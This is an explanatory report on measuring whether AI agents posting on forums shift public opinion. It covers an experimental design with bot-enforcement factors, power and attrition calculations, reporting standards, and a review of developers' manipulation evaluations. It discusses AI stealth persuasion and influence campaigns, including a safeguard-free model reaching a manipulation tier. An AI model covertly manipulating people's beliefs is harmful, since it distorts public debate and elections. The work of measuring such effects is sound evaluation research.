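Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two further ways to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Eligible researchers can ask a platform for public data, and vetted researchers can also apply through a national regulator for non-public data. Both routes are only for research on systemic risks in the EU, which include risks to elections and public debate.

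The detailed rules for non-public data, which took effect in October 2025, list individual users' exposure histories, A/B test results and content moderation records as examples of what researchers can request. Exposure histories would address the main measurement problem in Eady and colleagues' study, and moderation records could supply the missing takedown dates. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request if they don't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

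Access under Article 40 doesn't let researchers control which users see which content. A platform may have to share the results of an experiment it has already run, but it doesn't have to run a new one for researchers.

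## What would a sound evaluation look like from start to finish?

The study proposed here combines methods that researchers have so far mostly used separately. It would test whether AI agents change the share of members in the 400 traffic communities who support a congestion charge. That share starts at about half.

The study uses a *factorial design*, which means it varies two things at once. The evaluated agents are either present in a community or absent, and the platform either leaves the background bots alone or hides more of their posts. This gives four groups of 100 communities each.

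### Before the agents post

The team first writes down its main estimand, the effect the agents add on the platform as it stands. This is the difference in average support after eight weeks between communities with and without agents, where the platform leaves background bots in place. The agents reply to a fifth of members, as they would after the planned release, and the averages include members who never get a reply. The team also asks whether the effect changes when there are fewer background bots.

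Moderators in all 400 communities agree to take part before anyone knows which group each community will be in. A notice tells members of every community that labelled AI accounts may argue about a congestion charge, and a setting lets members hide those accounts. The team then invites randomly chosen members until 50 in each community have individually consented and proved that they are human. The study will therefore measure the effect of openly labelled agents in communities that accept them, and a covert campaign could have a different effect.

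For four weeks, the team surveys the panel and measures what share of the posts members see come from bots, correcting for detector error. It then sorts the communities by this share and divides the list into 100 blocks of four. Within each block, it randomly assigns one community to each of the four groups.

The team also fixes the list of panel members, the list of suspected bots and the end date. Trencséni found in simulations that checking the results daily and stopping at the first significant one produces too many false positives.

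### Running the study and reading the results

During the eight weeks, the team logs which posts each panel member sees, partly to check whether enforcement reduced exposure to background bots.

The main analysis compares communities according to their assignment, even if moderators removed some of the agents or few members saw their posts. The team shouldn't divide the average effect by the share of people who saw the agents, because a forum member who never sees an agent's post can still hear its argument from another member. That adjustment was reasonable in the UBI experiment because the chatbot was private.

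Suppose the final survey gives these levels of support, with 95% margins of error for the differences:

| | Agents absent | Agents present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background bots left alone | 50% | 52% | 2 points (± 2.4) |
| Background bots reduced | 48% | 52% | 4 points (± 2.4) |

The agents raised support by 3 points on average across the two rows (± 1.7). The first row answers the main question, and its result could be due to chance. The second row's result is statistically significant, but that contrast isn't enough to conclude that background bots weaken the agents. That conclusion depends on the difference between the rows, called the *interaction*, which is −2 points with a margin of 3.4. The true interaction could plausibly lie anywhere from −5.4 to +1.4, so the study doesn't show whether background bots weaken the agents, strengthen them or make no difference.

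The team should also report how much missing answers could change the result. In Velez and colleagues' UBI experiment, 19% of the people randomly assigned did not complete the final survey. Suppose the forum study does better, with answers from 92% of the panel in communities without agents and 90% in communities with them, and the agents appear to raise support from 50% to 53%. If the missing people could have answered in any way, the effect could be anywhere from −6.3 to +11.7 points. If the agents made no one more likely to answer, Lee bounds narrow the range to between 1.9 and 4.1 points. Following up with missing panel members may therefore be more useful than recruiting more communities.

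### How small an effect could the study detect?

For a yes-or-no question with support near 50%, each person's answer has a variance of 0.25. With $J$ communities, $m$ people surveyed in each and half of the communities treated, the standard error of the agents' average effect is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.25 \times \left[1 + (m-1) \times \text{intraclass correlation}\right]}{J \times m}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.49}{20{,}000}} = 0.0086$$

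where the intraclass correlation is 0.01. A study with *80% power* finds a significant result in 80% of cases if the true effect has the assumed size. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires an effect 2.8 times as large as the standard error.

| Comparison | Smallest effect the study can reliably detect | Communities needed to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' average effect, across both levels of bots | 2.4 points | 2,300 |
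| Agents' effect where bots are left alone | 3.4 points | 4,700 |
| Interaction between agents and bots | 4.8 points | 9,400 |

The interaction is harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences, which doubles the standard error. The enforcement factor also makes the main estimate less precise, because only half of the communities keep their usual bots. A team that cares only about the added effect should leave out that factor and use all 400 communities, which would let it detect an effect as small as 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

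Even 2.4 points may be larger than the true effect. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted the hypothetical vote on UBI by about 1 point. If the agents on the forum had a 1-point average effect, this study would detect it only about one time in five.

### What earlier answers can save

The more closely earlier answers predict later ones, the more precision the team gains by adjusting for them. Suppose a person's answers at any two times have a correlation of 0.7, and so do a community's average answers.

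| Surveys | Variance compared with one final survey | Smallest detectable average effect | Communities needed to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after | 100% | 2.4 points | 2,300 |
| One before, one after | 51% | 1.7 points | 1,200 |
| One before, two after | 36% | 1.5 points | 840 |
| Two before, two after | 27% | 1.3 points | 640 |

The gain from a second follow-up survey depends on the agents having had their full effect by the first one, which they may not have. Velez and colleagues asked one of their UBI questions every week during treatment, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, all below the final result of 0.034. If the effect is still growing, averaging early and late surveys would give a more precise estimate of a smaller effect. Frequent questions about a congestion charge could also make the panel pay more attention to the agents than other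 members do.

A scale with several questions would probably help more than extra surveys. Velez and colleagues' three-question index gave a one-sided p-value of 0.025 for stealth persuasion, while a yes-or-no version of one question gave 0.224. With 2,566 people divided roughly as theirs were, an unadjusted comparison would have a standard error of about 0.040 standard deviations, but theirs was 0.018. Adjusting for participants' earlier views therefore seems to have removed about 80% of the variance in the index. By the same calculation, it removed only about half of the variance in the yes-or-no version, if support was near 50%.

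If the forum team achieved the same 80% reduction, it could detect an average effect of 0.022 standard deviations with its original 400 communities, enough to find an effect as small as the one in the UBI experiment. The smallest interaction it could detect would still be 0.043 standard deviations, which is larger than the UBI effect.

### If enforcement removes only half of the bots

The calculations above take the size of the interaction as given, but it depends on how many bots the platform removes. On the earlier curve $R(d) = 12d/(d+5)$, an agent adds 0.55 points for users who meet five background bots and 2.0 points for users who meet none, a difference of 1.45. If enforcement only halves the number of bots to 2.5 per user, the agent adds 0.94 points, which is 0.40 more than with five bots. Detecting this smaller difference with the same power would take about 14 times as many communities.

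The team also can't estimate the effect of removing every bot by doubling the result. That would give 0.8 instead of 1.45, because on this curve removing the last few bots has the largest effect. The team should report the interaction for the reduction that enforcement achieved, using bots' share of the posts that the panel saw in each group.

If operators move their bots out of the communities with extra enforcement, users there might meet 2.5 bots while users elsewhere meet 7.5. The comparison would then cover a wider range than the team intended, and the communities without extra enforcement would no longer represent the platform as it normally is. Operators are less likely to move their bots if the platform hides the bots' posts without telling the operators than if it suspends the accounts. Hiding posts also lets the platform hide a bot in some communities and leave it visible in others.

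Enforcement also mistakenly hides some posts written by people. If it hides many, the loss of those posts could explain a change in support. Panel members can help by reporting which of their posts disappeared.

### Without the platform's cooperation

A team without the platform's help can still randomly assign its own agents to communities whose moderators agree. On platforms such as Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, the moderators could also do the extra bot removal. They see less data than the platform, so they would probably remove fewer bots. The team would estimate bot levels from public posts and could ask panel members to install a browser extension that logs what they see.

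Recruiting enough communities is the main difficulty. With 60 communities of 50 panel members each, the study could detect an average effect as small as 6.2 points, or 4.5 points with a survey beforehand. With so few communities, the team should drop the enforcement factor and report baseline saturation as background information.

If moderators refuse, the extension can insert the agents' replies into individual participants' pages. If the team randomizes 3,000 people and surveys them beforehand, it could detect an effect as small as about 3.7 points. This design is more precise than the 60-community study, but it measures only the direct effect.

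### What every influence evaluation should report

- The estimand in one sentence, including how many people the agents reach, what happens to background bots, whose outcomes count and when the team measures them.
- The model version, its instructions, and whether people could tell that the accounts were AI.
- The share of accounts, posts and exposures that were automated before the study, with the detector's sensitivity and specificity.
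- What the team randomized, how many units there were, and how much contact crossed between groups.
- How often each group saw the evaluated agents and background bots, and how many agents the platform removed.
- Who produced the outcome, and how the team knows they were people.
- How many subjects the team assigned and how many answered, in each group.
- The estimate by assignment, with its margin of error and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect.
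- The range of effects that remains possible under stated assumptions about bots, missing answers and spillover.

Reporting the smallest detectable effect is especially important when a result is null. In the 60-community study, a finding of "no significant effect" would not rule out that the agents shift support by several points.

### What developers and regulators measure now

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The definition covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The Code has 29 signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic,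 according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU rules.

The Code sets standards for how well developers test a model, but it doesn't specify an estimand. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations are accurate in the test setting, which they can show with large samples and adequate statistical power. They must also ensure that the results are a reasonable guide to the world outside the test, for example by documenting how the test setting differs from it. The Code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, simulations and studies with people, so a developer could argue that it had complied without measuring anyone's opinion. The Code does list interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, which is a reason to consider background bots.

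A study like the one proposed above would be slow for a pre-release test. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, while the agents alone would need 40, after four weeks of baseline measurement. The study fits better with the monitoring that the Code also requires after release, which can include supporting academic research. At a meeting in July 2026, the EU's AI Office discussed complementing pre-release tests with data on how people use models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

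Among the developers' tests described here, Google DeepMind's comes closest to measuring influence on people. In a study announced in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to no AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such explicit instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again, along with behaviour. They found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so counting such tactics can't replace measuring their effect. The study's design estimates the AI's direct effect in a setting without background bots.

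Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model" in high-stakes situations, with severe additional harm as a likely result. Read literally, this excludes people who hear the model's argument from someone else. The framework measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, so a model isn't rated less dangerous because other companies' models are already widespread. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, however, the company can consider what other public models can do, which is closer to assessing the effect the release would add.

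OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that measures such as monitoring after release may address these risks better than tests beforehand. This is partly convincing, because a persuasive model still needs accounts and an audience, and a test in a chat window doesn't measure access to either. But monitoring doesn't show whether readers changed their minds.

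The framework also defines capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, although the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers for all four. The public document is a summary, so the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may include the manipulation tiers.

Anthropic tests whether its models can and will run influence campaigns. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range associated with the company's second tier for manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test uses simulated people as targets and appears too easy to distinguish between strong models. The November card for the 5.2 models also has a section on influence campaigns, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

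In a separate test with simulated conversations, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to attempts to use it for influence operations 90% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time. These results are evidence about misuse safeguards, but they don't show how persuasive the remaining 10% or 6% of responses would be.

| Developer's evidence | What it measures | Estimand it supports |
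|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's study with people | Attitudes and behaviour after random assignment | Direct effect without background bots |
| Anthropic's campaign test | Performance against simulated targets | None for people |
| Anthropic's simulated conversations | How often the model responds appropriately | None for people |
| OpenAI's monitoring | How people use or misuse the model | None without a comparison group |

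None of these tests estimates an added effect or a global effect on a live platform. It is also unclear where manipulation fits in some companies' own safety policies. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, its main policy for severe risks. Anthropic assesses manipulation under its compliance framework but has no threshold for it in its Responsible Scaling Policy. This suggests that both companies assess manipulation partly because the EU's Code requires it.
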